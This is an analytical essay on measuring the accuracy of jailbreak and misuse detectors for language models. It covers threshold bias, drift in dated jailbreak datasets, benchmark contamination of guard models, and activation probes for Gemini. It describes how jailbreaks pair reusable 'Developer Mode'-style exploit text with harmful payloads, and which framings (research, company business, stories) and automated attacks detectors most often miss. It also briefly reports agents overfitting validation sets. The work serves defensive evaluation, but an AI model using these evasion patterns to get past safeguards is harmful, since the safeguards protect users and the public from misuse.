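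Their explanation is that a good strategy takes few words to describe, so it has little room for the quirks of a particular validation set. To test this, they summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had only the training data. The new agent matched the original, within a 5% margin, at 38 of 41 points where the original had improved its best score. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores.

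The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these gains. Failure to reproduce a result correctly flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

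The validation sets for these tasks contained at least 5,000 examples each, and a much smaller set can give a very different result. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent tried to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent tried 34 methods, and the only error it saw was a validation error based on six models. That error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the six models without finding one that generalized.

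Small gains can also matter a lot when the result depends on passing a cutoff. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in Kaggle-style contests, where choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. A small gain could similarly decide whether a safety classifier meets a fixed standard for release.

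### Error rates instead of rankings

The Delft experiment is reassuring for someone choosing among classifiers that all had the same opportunity to tune on the test set. It is less reassuring for a developer who has to state a miss rate or false-positive rate, because a ranking of the classifiers doesn't provide either rate.

If a developer overstates a detection rate of 90% by 2.5 points, the reported miss rate is 7.5% instead of 10%, which is too low by a quarter. The proportional error grows as the classifiers improve. Suppose that 20 equally good classifiers each miss 1% of attacks, or an average of five in 500. If their errors are independent, the one that scores best will miss only about 1.4 of the 500 on average, so the developer will report a miss rate of about 0.28%. Real attacks will get through more than three times as often as that. The same arithmetic applies to a false-positive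 rate of 1% measured on 500 benign prompts. Correlated errors would make the discrepancy smaller, but a developer can't assume that they remove it.

The bias comes from comparing many classifiers or thresholds and keeping the one whose results look best. Setting a threshold alone need not cause much bias. For example, if a developer places the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 benign prompts, the classifier will on average flag almost exactly 1% of new prompts from the same source, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

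None of these experiments includes drift. Fregonara and colleagues shuffled each pool before dividing it, Bertran and colleagues split their evaluation data at random, and the correction by Xu and colleagues treats test items as independent draws from one fixed source. Their results therefore describe cases where new data resembles the old. If attackers change their methods between May and June, a threshold tuned on June's prompts may do better in June because it suits the new attacks, and the gap between test tuning and validation tuning could be much larger than in the table. The eight-point fall on CIFAR-10.1 suggests that a sealed later period may be more useful for revealing such changes than for removing selection bias.

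Developers of safety classifiers also tend to read the prompts that got through, work out why, and add similar examples to the training data. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but it makes them more like the agents that could read the validation examples than the agents that saw only a score. The small gaps from random search are therefore a poor guide to how far a red-team score can drift from the classifier's true performance after several rounds of such repairs.

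## A jailbreak detector tested forward through 2023

The experiments on tuning with the test set used shuffled data, so they show little about what happens when attackers change their methods. Studying that requires dated attacks, which few jailbreak collections have. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected ten months of dated prompts from 2023, trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the other nine. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With weekly retraining, it missed about 0.3% of them over the whole period.

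The test runs in proper time order, which is rare in this field. But the researchers describe no validation period, and many of the later jailbreaks reuse earlier texts, so a developer working in 2023 would probably have had worse results.

### Ten jailbreaks a day

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The researchers looked for human-written jailbreaks that need only one message and work with many different harmful requests. Each jailbreak consists of an exploit and a payload. The exploit is reusable text, such as a long passage telling ChatGPT to behave as if it were in "Developer Mode". The payload is the harmful request the user adds.

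Most of the jailbreaks use exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on how well they worked. From 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers recovered 76 suitable exploits and their vote counts. Votes don't show how often people used an exploit, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten exploits for each day. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose exploits in proportion to their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), so an exploit with 60 of the 600 total net votes would have a 10% chance of being drawn. Experienced users chose exploits in proportion to how fast their net votes were rising. This gave 3,000 jailbreaks, whose mix changed as new exploits became popular.

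Another 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, which the researchers relabelled by hand because the original labels were unreliable. They paired each exploit that lacked a payload with a different harmful request from a pool of more than 3,900. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

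For the detector, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared a version trained once with versions that they retrained regularly on all the data so far. Some of these received the true labels for the new prompts. Others labelled the new prompts themselves, and the next version trained on those labels as though they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at three false-positive rates:

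| True labels at the start | Retraining | At 1% | At 0.3% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| One month | Weekly, true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% | – |
| One week | Weekly, true labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | – |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% | not reached |
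| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% | – |

When the detector started with a month of true labels, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on true ones. Its own labels worked much less well when it started with only a week of true labels. In that case, it did slightly worse at a false-positive rate of 1% than a detector that never retrained, and it could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

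The effect of retraining a detector on its own labels also depended on the model and how much of it was trained. With a month of true labels and a false-positive rate of 1%, retraining TinyLlama, a smaller model, on its own labels raised its detection rate only from 93.5% to 94.6%, while retraining it on true labels raised the rate to 99.7%. With the Llama model frozen and only a final classification layer trained, retraining on its own labels lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%.

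Malware researchers call this danger self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that the classifier's labels become less reliable as the data change, and training on the wrong ones reinforces the errors. *MORPH* (2024) reports that an earlier Android malware detector that updated itself this way had an F1 score 2.65% lower with the updates than without them. Piet and colleagues attribute their better result to slow drift, meaning that the exploits changed gradually enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's.

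Having people label a few examples may be a good compromise. When Pendlebury and colleagues used true labels for the 1% of new apps that a malware detector was least sure about, its average F1 score over two years rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling every app raised it to 0.82. Piet and colleagues tried something similar without human labels, retraining their detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector that was never retrained. Uncertain prompts are the most useful for a person to label, but a detector is also most likely to label them wrongly.

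### Rules from Android malware

Pendlebury and colleagues had already set out three conditions for a realistic test over time, because published F1 scores for Android malware detectors, some as high as 0.99, looked too good. Enforcing the conditions lowered the scores and changed the ranking of the three detectors tested. The one with the highest published score came last, with an average monthly F1 of 0.32, and a neural network came first with 0.64. In the Delft experiment, by contrast, tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings. When developers choose between detectors, ignoring time order may therefore be a more serious mistake than tuning on the test set.

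One condition is that all the training data be older than all the test data. The jailbreak study meets it going by the prompts' dates, but these are partly artificial. The researchers treated the day an exploit's votes peaked as the day it first appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. An exploit posted in March whose votes peaked in June therefore counts as new in June, although a developer could have trained on it in the spring. This probably exaggerates the drift. On the other hand, the Llama model came out in 2024, so its original training data may well include these exploits and discussions of them. That would make the later jailbreaks easier to recognise than they would have been in 2023.

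Harmful and benign test items must also come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can separate them by signs of their age, such as calls to newer Android functions. Piet and colleagues took their benign prompts from the same ten months as the jailbreaks, but from a different source, which can cause a similar problem. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) took benign apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Five detectors reached F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.94. When the researchers swapped the sources in the test data, the scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.08, because the detectors had largely learned to recognise the store.

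Prompt classifiers can rely on the same shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts. One had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but only 0.912 on datasets left out of training entirely. In the jailbreak study, 54 of the jailbreaks appeared in WildChat, the source of the benign prompts. A separate detection rate for these 54 would be a useful check, though a rough one with so few prompts.

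The benign prompts may also be too easy to classify. The researchers discarded JailbreakHub's benign prompts, many of which involved role-play, because they were not typical of what people ask chatbots. That is reasonable for estimating the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, but it leaves out many of the harmless prompts that most resemble jailbreaks. People who write interactive fiction could therefore face far more refusals than a rate of 0.1% suggests.

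The remaining condition is a realistic proportion of harmful items in the test data. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10% malware, based on several estimates for Android apps. About 17% of the prompts in the jailbreak study are jailbreaks, which is surely much higher than in ordinary traffic. The proportion doesn't change the detection rate or the false-positive rate, but it changes the share of flagged prompts that are really jailbreaks. With a detection rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flagged prompts in this dataset would be jailbreaks. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about half of the flagged prompts would be benign. A detector retrained on its own labels would learn from about as many false jailbreaks as real ones, so self-labelling may not work as well on real traffic as it did here.

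A test with a single starting month may also give an unusually good or bad result. On one Android dataset, Chow and colleagues found that a detector's average F1 score in the year after training ranged from 0.42 to 0.83, depending on the year it had trained on. Piet and colleagues started only once, in late February. Starting again in April, June and August would show whether a fixed detector declines at about the same speed each time.

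### What a validation period would change

To measure detection "at a 1% false-positive rate", evaluators find the score threshold that flags 1% of the benign test prompts, then count the jailbreaks that score at least as high. This requires the test prompts and their labels, which a developer doesn't have when the test week begins. Piet and colleagues mention no threshold fixed in advance for this detector. They report how much it could catch with a well-chosen threshold, but not whether anyone could have chosen that threshold beforehand.

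This probably does little harm to the comparison between fixed and retrained detectors, since both get the same help. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) checked a similar comparison between intrusion detection methods in a simulated company network, and the better method kept its lead when the thresholds were fixed beforehand on separate data. Error rates can be much less dependable than such comparisons. In Canale's malware tests, one classifier with a fixed threshold flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from its training data.

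If May is the validation period and June is the test period, the developer would report June's detection rate and its actual false-positive rate, which might differ from the intended rate. Weekly retraining complicates this because each new version may score the same prompts differently.

The jailbreak dataset is rather small for setting a threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It has about 2,000 benign prompts a month, so the threshold depends on only two of them. Even if benign traffic didn't change, a threshold placed at the second-highest score would have a true false-positive rate between 0.02% and 0.24% nine times out of ten. Reducing the typical error to a fifth of the target rate would take about 25,000 benign prompts, more than the whole dataset contains. A 1% target is much easier, because the threshold then depends on about twenty prompts a month.

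Other choices should also be made using the validation period. Piet and colleagues compared models, retraining intervals and amounts of data by their results on the later months. They chose TinyLlama's learning rate because it performed best "in our evaluations", and they don't describe a separate set for this. The best and worst options mostly differ by a point or more, so luck in selection is unlikely to explain all of the gaps. A developer who adopted the best combination would still need data from after those months to find out how well it works.

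Pendlebury and colleagues show how to make such choices properly. They tuned the proportion of malware in the training data using only the last four months of the training year. In one case they looked for the proportion that would catch the most malware while flagging at most 5% of benign apps. For the two older detectors, this was 50% instead of 10%. In the two-year test that followed, one of them missed 1,793 malicious apps instead of 3,851, but its false positives rose from 965 to 3,728, which is roughly 6% of the benign apps and slightly above the limit.

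### Old exploits with new payloads

Suppose a March prompt combines the "Developer Mode" text with a request for a phishing email, and an October prompt combines the same text with a request for malware. A check for exact duplicates won't match them because the requests differ. But most of the words are the same, so a detector trained on the March prompt will probably recognise the October one.

This must happen often in the jailbreak dataset. Two of the 76 exploits were never picked in the daily draws, so the other 74 supplied all 3,000 prompts, an average of 41 each. An exploit with a 1% chance on each draw has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a 30-day training month. Popular exploits also keep coming back because novices choose by accumulated votes. The unique payloads prevent the detector from memorising harmful requests, but it can still memorise exploits.

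Repeated exploits in the test data can hide a detector's poor performance on new ones. In a hypothetical test month with 300 jailbreaks, 270 reuse exploits from the training data and 30 use new ones. A detector that catches 269 of the old and 17 of the new has an overall detection rate of 95%, but a rate of only 57% on new exploits.

It also makes the results less certain than 3,900 jailbreaks would suggest. In the last month, the fixed detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, or about 20 prompts if the dataset is spread evenly over time. A single popular exploit that the detector always missed could account for all of them. The researchers give a margin of two percentage points for the fixed detector, based on ten training runs with different random seeds, but that margin doesn't account for chance in which exploits became popular. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed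 Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Its system detected a change in the incoming prompts in 17 of 20 tests with real jailbreaks, but 14 of those detections came from resampling the same 22 prompts.

Grouping the prompts by exploit would help. The developer would assign each exploit, with its close variants, to the period in which it first appears, and report separate detection rates for old and new exploits. Chow and colleagues do something similar for malware by tracking the share of test items that belong to families already in the training data. Piet and colleagues already matched JailbreakHub prompts to JailbreakChat exploits by their first 150 characters, and removed 18 prompts dated before the exploit's supposed first appearance. The same matching could sort the test prompts into old and new exploits, although it would miss variants with a different opening.

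The validation period needs new exploits as well. If it contains only repeats, the developer will choose the settings and threshold that best recognise old attacks. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) followed a stricter procedure for a monitor that raises an alarm when a run of prompts fits no known attack method. They set the alarm threshold using only known methods, fixed it, and then tested the monitor on methods they had held back. One version detected 46% of the unseen attack sources, and another detected 65%.

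Old exploits should still count in the results, because real users keep sending them. Chow and colleagues' industry partners confirmed that malware still circulates years after it first appears. The monthly detection rate on new exploits will also be imprecise, because seventy-four exploits over ten months is about seven a month, and missing one of seven lowers the rate by 14 points.

Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of attack that were missing from their dataset. In GCG and AutoDAN, a program searches for text that gets past a model's safeguards. The retrained detector caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts, so its 99.7% figure applies to new exploits that resemble old ones. They also built a second detector, which looks at prompts that have already produced a harmful reply. It removes the payload, tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests, and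 counts how many kinds of harm result. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, at a false-positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction gives its detection rate as 4.1%, but the tables show that this is the miss rate.)

### Using 2023 data in 2026

The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% is a poor forecast for a detector deployed in 2026. The researchers measured it on attacks that people wrote by hand and shared on a public website, and they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. Misses could well rise faster against attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers also left out attacks that unfold over several messages, which may change at a different speed.

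A high score on these prompts would also mean less today. The exploits have been public since 2023, and a model trained since then may have seen many of them. They were popular because they worked on that year's chatbots, and some may no longer work on any chatbot. A developer can still use them to check that an update hasn't made a detector worse at recognising old attacks.

The study's design is now more useful than its numbers. A developer can replay the ten months to compare retraining schedules or find how many human labels are needed to prevent self-poisoning, then test the best schemes again on recent traffic. A company's own logs would also record when each exploit arrived and how often people used it, which Piet and colleagues had to guess from votes.

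## Public test sets that guard models have shared since 2023

Developers usually test guard models on a few public prompt sets, which they treat as a single undated pool. Later guards often train on data published alongside the same sets, so high scores are hard to interpret. In a November 2025 study, the most accurate guard classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Some of that drop probably reflects what the new prompts asked, but the study's design can't show how much.

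### Seven sets and the guards tested on them

Researchers often test guard models on the same seven public sets. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 messages from real chatbot users, and OpenAI's moderation set has 1,680 texts labelled by type of harm. Aegis, HarmBench and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests, some disguised. BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

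Inan, Upasani and colleagues tested Meta's first guard model on two of these sets and trained it on neither (*Llama Guard*, 2023). Rao, Han and colleagues released a guard together with WildGuardTest and a matching training set (*WildGuard*, 2024). Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) came a month later, and Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) took most of its English test sets from the WildGuard paper. Sai, Wen and Chen compared their model, CoLaGuard, with about 20 others on the sets used for an earlier guard, GuardReasoner (*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, 2026). Islam, Alam and Surdeanu trained separate versions of a guard, LR-GUARD, on three of the sets (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026).

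| Guard and paper | Public sets reported | Matching training data used | Threshold and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues | OpenAI moderation, ToxicChat | No | Main results need no threshold; 500 training steps, reason not stated |
| WildGuard, Rao and colleagues | All seven | WildGuard, and prompts from Aegis's training set | Yes-or-no answer, so no threshold |
| *ShieldGemma* | OpenAI moderation, ToxicChat | No | "Optimal F1" on each set; checkpoint chosen on validation data |
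| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | All seven | Not stated | Better of two modes on each test set |
| GuardReasoner, as described by Sai and colleagues | All seven | WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails, ToxicChat | Generated label, so no threshold |
| CoLaGuard, Sai and colleagues | All seven | Same as GuardReasoner | Generated label; choice of checkpoint not stated |
| LR-GUARD, Islam and colleagues | Aegis 2.0, WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, XSTest | One set for each version | Generated label; three training epochs, reason not stated |

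Guard models continued to share public test sets through late 2026. *RealGuard* (2026) reports results on five of the seven sets, and *ADTGuard* (2026) uses the whole WildGuard training set and 1,709 examples from the WildGuard test set.

Using a matching training set is legitimate, and it isn't contamination as long as the test prompts and their near copies stay out. But it makes the test much easier, because both sets share the same sources, style and labelling rules. Islam and colleagues' results show how much easier. The table gives LR-GUARD's F1 scores, averaged over three training runs:

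| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardTest | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test set, the version with matching training data scores 6 to 15 points higher than the other two. Tuning on the test set added only 0.1 to 1.8 points on average in the Delft experiment. The scores without matching training data are therefore a better guide for a company whose users' messages don't resemble any of these sets.

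### Thresholds chosen on the test sets

ShieldGemma outputs a probability, and its developers report "optimal F1", which normally means the highest F1 that any threshold achieves on the test data. By this measure, the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 0.704 on ToxicChat, but its F1 in Sai and colleagues' comparison is only 0.069. The two papers report similar scores for the next larger model, 0.69 and 0.68. The small model ranks ToxicChat prompts reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.862 in *HoloAegis* (2026), so the later comparison most likely used a threshold or prompt that suited the model badly. A company deploying the model needs a threshold, and an optimal F1 doesn't provide one.

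Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode blocks controversial prompts and its loose mode lets them through, so choosing a mode is like choosing between two thresholds. The technical report gives the largest model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets, using whichever mode scored higher on each set. With the same mode on every set, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose. PolyGuard, a rival model, scored 87.0, so Qwen3Guard leads only if its mode can change from one test set to the next.

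This gain of nearly four points comes from the sets' different standards of harm rather than from luck. On ToxicChat the loose mode scored 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis the loose mode scored 76.0 and the strict mode 91.4. A small validation sample from each set would probably have led to the same choices. But a company with one stream of users has to pick one mode, and it can't use the average of 90.0 to predict how either will perform.

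Researchers sometimes choose the threshold or mode for a rival's classifier. Inan and colleagues tried six cut-offs for Microsoft's Azure content filter and used the best one for each dataset. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode because that mode scored highest. This favors the rival, but the published score is then for a setting chosen with the test results in view. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) gives yes-or-no answers by default. Users can instead set their own threshold on the probability of risk, but the default's error rates then no longer apply.

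Sharing test sets does make errors easier to notice. Sai and colleagues list an F1 of 99.5 for Llama Guard 3 on Aegis, but the Qwen3Guard report lists 71.5 on Aegis and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests. Someone probably copied the 99.5 into the wrong column.

### Ten guards on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 800 were harmful requests and jailbreaks from public collections, about 500 were harmless public prompts, and 145 were new. Ten of the new prompts were benign, and the guards were supposed to refuse the other 135. Of those, 47 presented the request as research and 28 as company business. Six other kinds had ten prompts each, including emotional appeals, attempts to override the model's instructions, and borderline questions.

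Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. But accuracy combines the detection rate with performance on benign prompts, which made up 38% of the public group and 7% of the new one. The ranges below are approximate detection rates for the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals, and they allow for any result on the ten new benign prompts.

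| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B loses 26 points of accuracy, but its detection rate hardly changes. It lets nearly everything through, so its accuracy is high in a group with many benign prompts and low in a group with few. Qwen3Guard's detection rate falls by more than 50 points, so its problem is real by this measure too.

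Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop of 6.5 points could be due to chance. The Granite model's small drop is also weak evidence that it generalizes well. It correctly refused 49.9% of all harmful prompts but, according to Young's error analysis, allowed only 12.5%. For the rest, Young's software presumably couldn't read the reply as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases, the model answered the prompt instead of judging it.

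The margin of error covers only chance variation among prompts of this kind. More than half of the new prompts use two framings, research and company business, and Young acknowledges that the prompts may be biased towards styles expected to succeed. Another team's 145 prompts might have given quite different results.

Some of the new prompts also don't look harmful. One asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died, which no category in Qwen3Guard's policy seems to cover. Another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young classes this as a borderline case and, judging by the totals, guards were supposed to refuse it. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but they may have been applying a different policy from the one the guards had learned. Guards made errors on 96.8% of the prompts framed as company business, and some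 of those errors may be reasonable judgements that a question about security is harmless.

Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop, but accepts that the study can't prove it. The drop could also have occurred because developers made choices that suited the public sets, or because the new prompts are harder or of a different kind.

### Detectors that catch jailbreaks and miss plain requests

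A change in the kind of prompt can lower detection rates even more than Young found. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn wrote or collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of eleven types of harm, along with 330 benign and 330 borderline ones. They then disguised harmful requests to make 4,165 jailbreaks. Most used story or role-play templates, 548 used tricks such as reversed or encoded text, and an attacking model generated the other 60.

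In January and February 2025, the researchers tested five specialised safeguards and six general language models. The general models got a short instruction to output 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones. The table shows all five safeguards and two of the general models. (The paper's main table has the headings of its two detection columns reversed, as its breakdown by type of harm makes clear.)

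| System | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request when they were worded plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such systems recognise the surface patterns of known attacks, and that general ability matters more than specialised training. The first conclusion is well supported, although LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks rather than plain requests.

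The comparison with general models is less reliable. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling, which may have helped it, and NeMo itself ran on GPT-3.5, a general model, with a detailed prompt. The benchmark's dataset is private, but many of its requests and templates came from public collections, so any of the systems may have been trained on them. All the systems are also nearly two years old, so their ranking is weak evidence of how current ones compare.

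The results cast doubt on a claim of memorization made in the paper *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, had an F1 of 1.0 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.0 on prompts from JailbreakBench. But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, such as one for a phishing email. LLM Guard, which also comes from Protect AI, missed nearly all plain requests as well. A detector trained to spot attempts to manipulate a model could therefore score zero on JailbreakBench without having memorized anything.

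A guard model can score poorly on a test set that includes harms its policy doesn't cover. In *HoloAegis*, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUROC of 0.340 on HarmBench, which is worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this to harms that ShieldGemma's policy leaves out, including copyright violation and phishing.

### How to tell contamination from difficulty

To separate these explanations, researchers need new prompts made by the old procedure. WildGuardTest would suit this because Rao and colleagues describe how they built it. They generated requests in 13 categories of harm, along with benign look-alikes, and disguised some by combining two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. Three people labelled each of 1,725 prompts and replies, and the majority vote set the label. Researchers could repeat these steps today, keep the results private and test current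 guards on both the old and new sets.

The new set might still turn out harder by accident, as the new ImageNet photographs apparently did. A guard that can't have seen the old test set provides a check. The original Llama Guard came out in December 2023, six months before WildGuardTest, so any drop in its score between the old and new sets must come from the prompts. Suppose that its detection rate falls from 70% to 66% while a recent guard's falls from 90% to 78%. The recent guard's excess drop is

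(90 − 78) − (70 − 66) = 8 points.

Those eight points would be evidence of contamination or of choices made using the old set. Several older guards would be better than one, since a single guard might be weak on a tactic that is more common in the new set. Their detection rates should also be fairly close to the recent guard's, because the rate of a guard that catches only a fifth of attacks cannot fall far.

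The size of the excess helps distinguish contamination from selection. With more than 1,700 test prompts, choosing the best of a few dozen variants should add only a point or two, so an excess of eight points would suggest another cause. A developer with access to the training data can also search it for copies of the test prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with the training data of one guard in its comparison, compared with at least 3.2% for ToxicChat. If such a guard does much better on the overlapping prompts than on the others, and older guards don't, contamination is the likely reason.

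An easier experiment would show how much the framing of Young's prompts matters. Researchers could rewrite the public requests as company business or academic research, and state the new requests plainly. If Qwen3Guard missed the rewritten public requests as often as it missed the new ones, the framing would explain most of the drop. If it caught them, familiarity with the public requests would be a more plausible explanation. Researchers would first need to agree, under one written policy, on which prompts a guard should refuse.

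### What a dated batch would have shown

Alibaba could have collected a thousand harmful and several thousand benign prompts in August 2025, kept them private, and scored Qwen3Guard on them once before its September release. The developers would have had to choose the strict or loose mode first, using earlier data. They could then have reported one detection rate and one false-positive rate for the mode they recommended. Public sets can't provide this, partly because some contain no benign prompts. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, for example, the strict mode can never detect fewer than the loose one.

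Contamination would have been unlikely if Qwen3Guard's training data ended in July. A July batch collected by the same people in the same way would also have shown the developers how much detection normally varies from month to month. Young's new prompts have no comparable earlier batch, so nobody can tell whether 33.8% reflects a change in attacks or just how this batch was written.

Dating the prompts wouldn't by itself explain a drop in performance. If Qwen3Guard had done badly on the August prompts, its developers would still have needed to run an older guard on both batches to find out whether the prompts had become harder. But they would have known about the problem before the release, and they could have used the August prompts in the next round of validation.

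## Google's misuse probes for Gemini: thresholds set on one distribution and tested on others

A dated batch of prompts can show that a classifier has become less accurate only after people have changed what they send. Developers can look for such problems earlier by tuning the classifier on some kinds of input and testing it on others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for detectors of cyber misuse, setting each threshold using two kinds of input and testing it on nine. The selected detector missed 9% of short attack requests, a kind of input included in the validation data, but 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, which the validation data did not include.

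### Reading the model's own activations

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports computational savings of six orders of magnitude over monitors that are language models themselves. But a probe depends on the model it was trained on, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that updating the model can move a fixed threshold's false-positive rate away from its target.

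The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, w is a list of learned weights, and n is the number of tokens. Averaging works badly on long prompts. Suppose that a 50-token request for malware scores 4 per token, and a million tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, as if the request weren't there.

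The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average of every run of ten consecutive tokens, with more weight on tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and keeps the highest average, which is 4 in the example. But a long harmless prompt has more chances than a short one to contain a high-scoring passage, so a threshold that suits short prompts may flag too many long ones. Another of their probes, which adds up 20 separate maximum scores, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82.1% of benign long ones.

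### Nine kinds of error

The probes screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows which kinds of input the researchers used in training and validation, and the test results for three detectors. The plain attention probe takes an average over the whole prompt, weighted by relevance. Flash acts as a detector when prompted to classify the request.

| Test input | Training | Validation | Plain attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
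|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign, wrongly flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | yes | no | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | yes | no | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long prompts full of code | no | no | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful, missed** | | | | | |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
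| Attacks built up over several turns | yes | no | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests inside long code | no | no | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | | | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The plain attention probe looks about as good as the selected one on the two kinds of input in the validation data. A developer couldn't tell from those data that the plain probe misses nearly nine in ten attacks hidden in long code.

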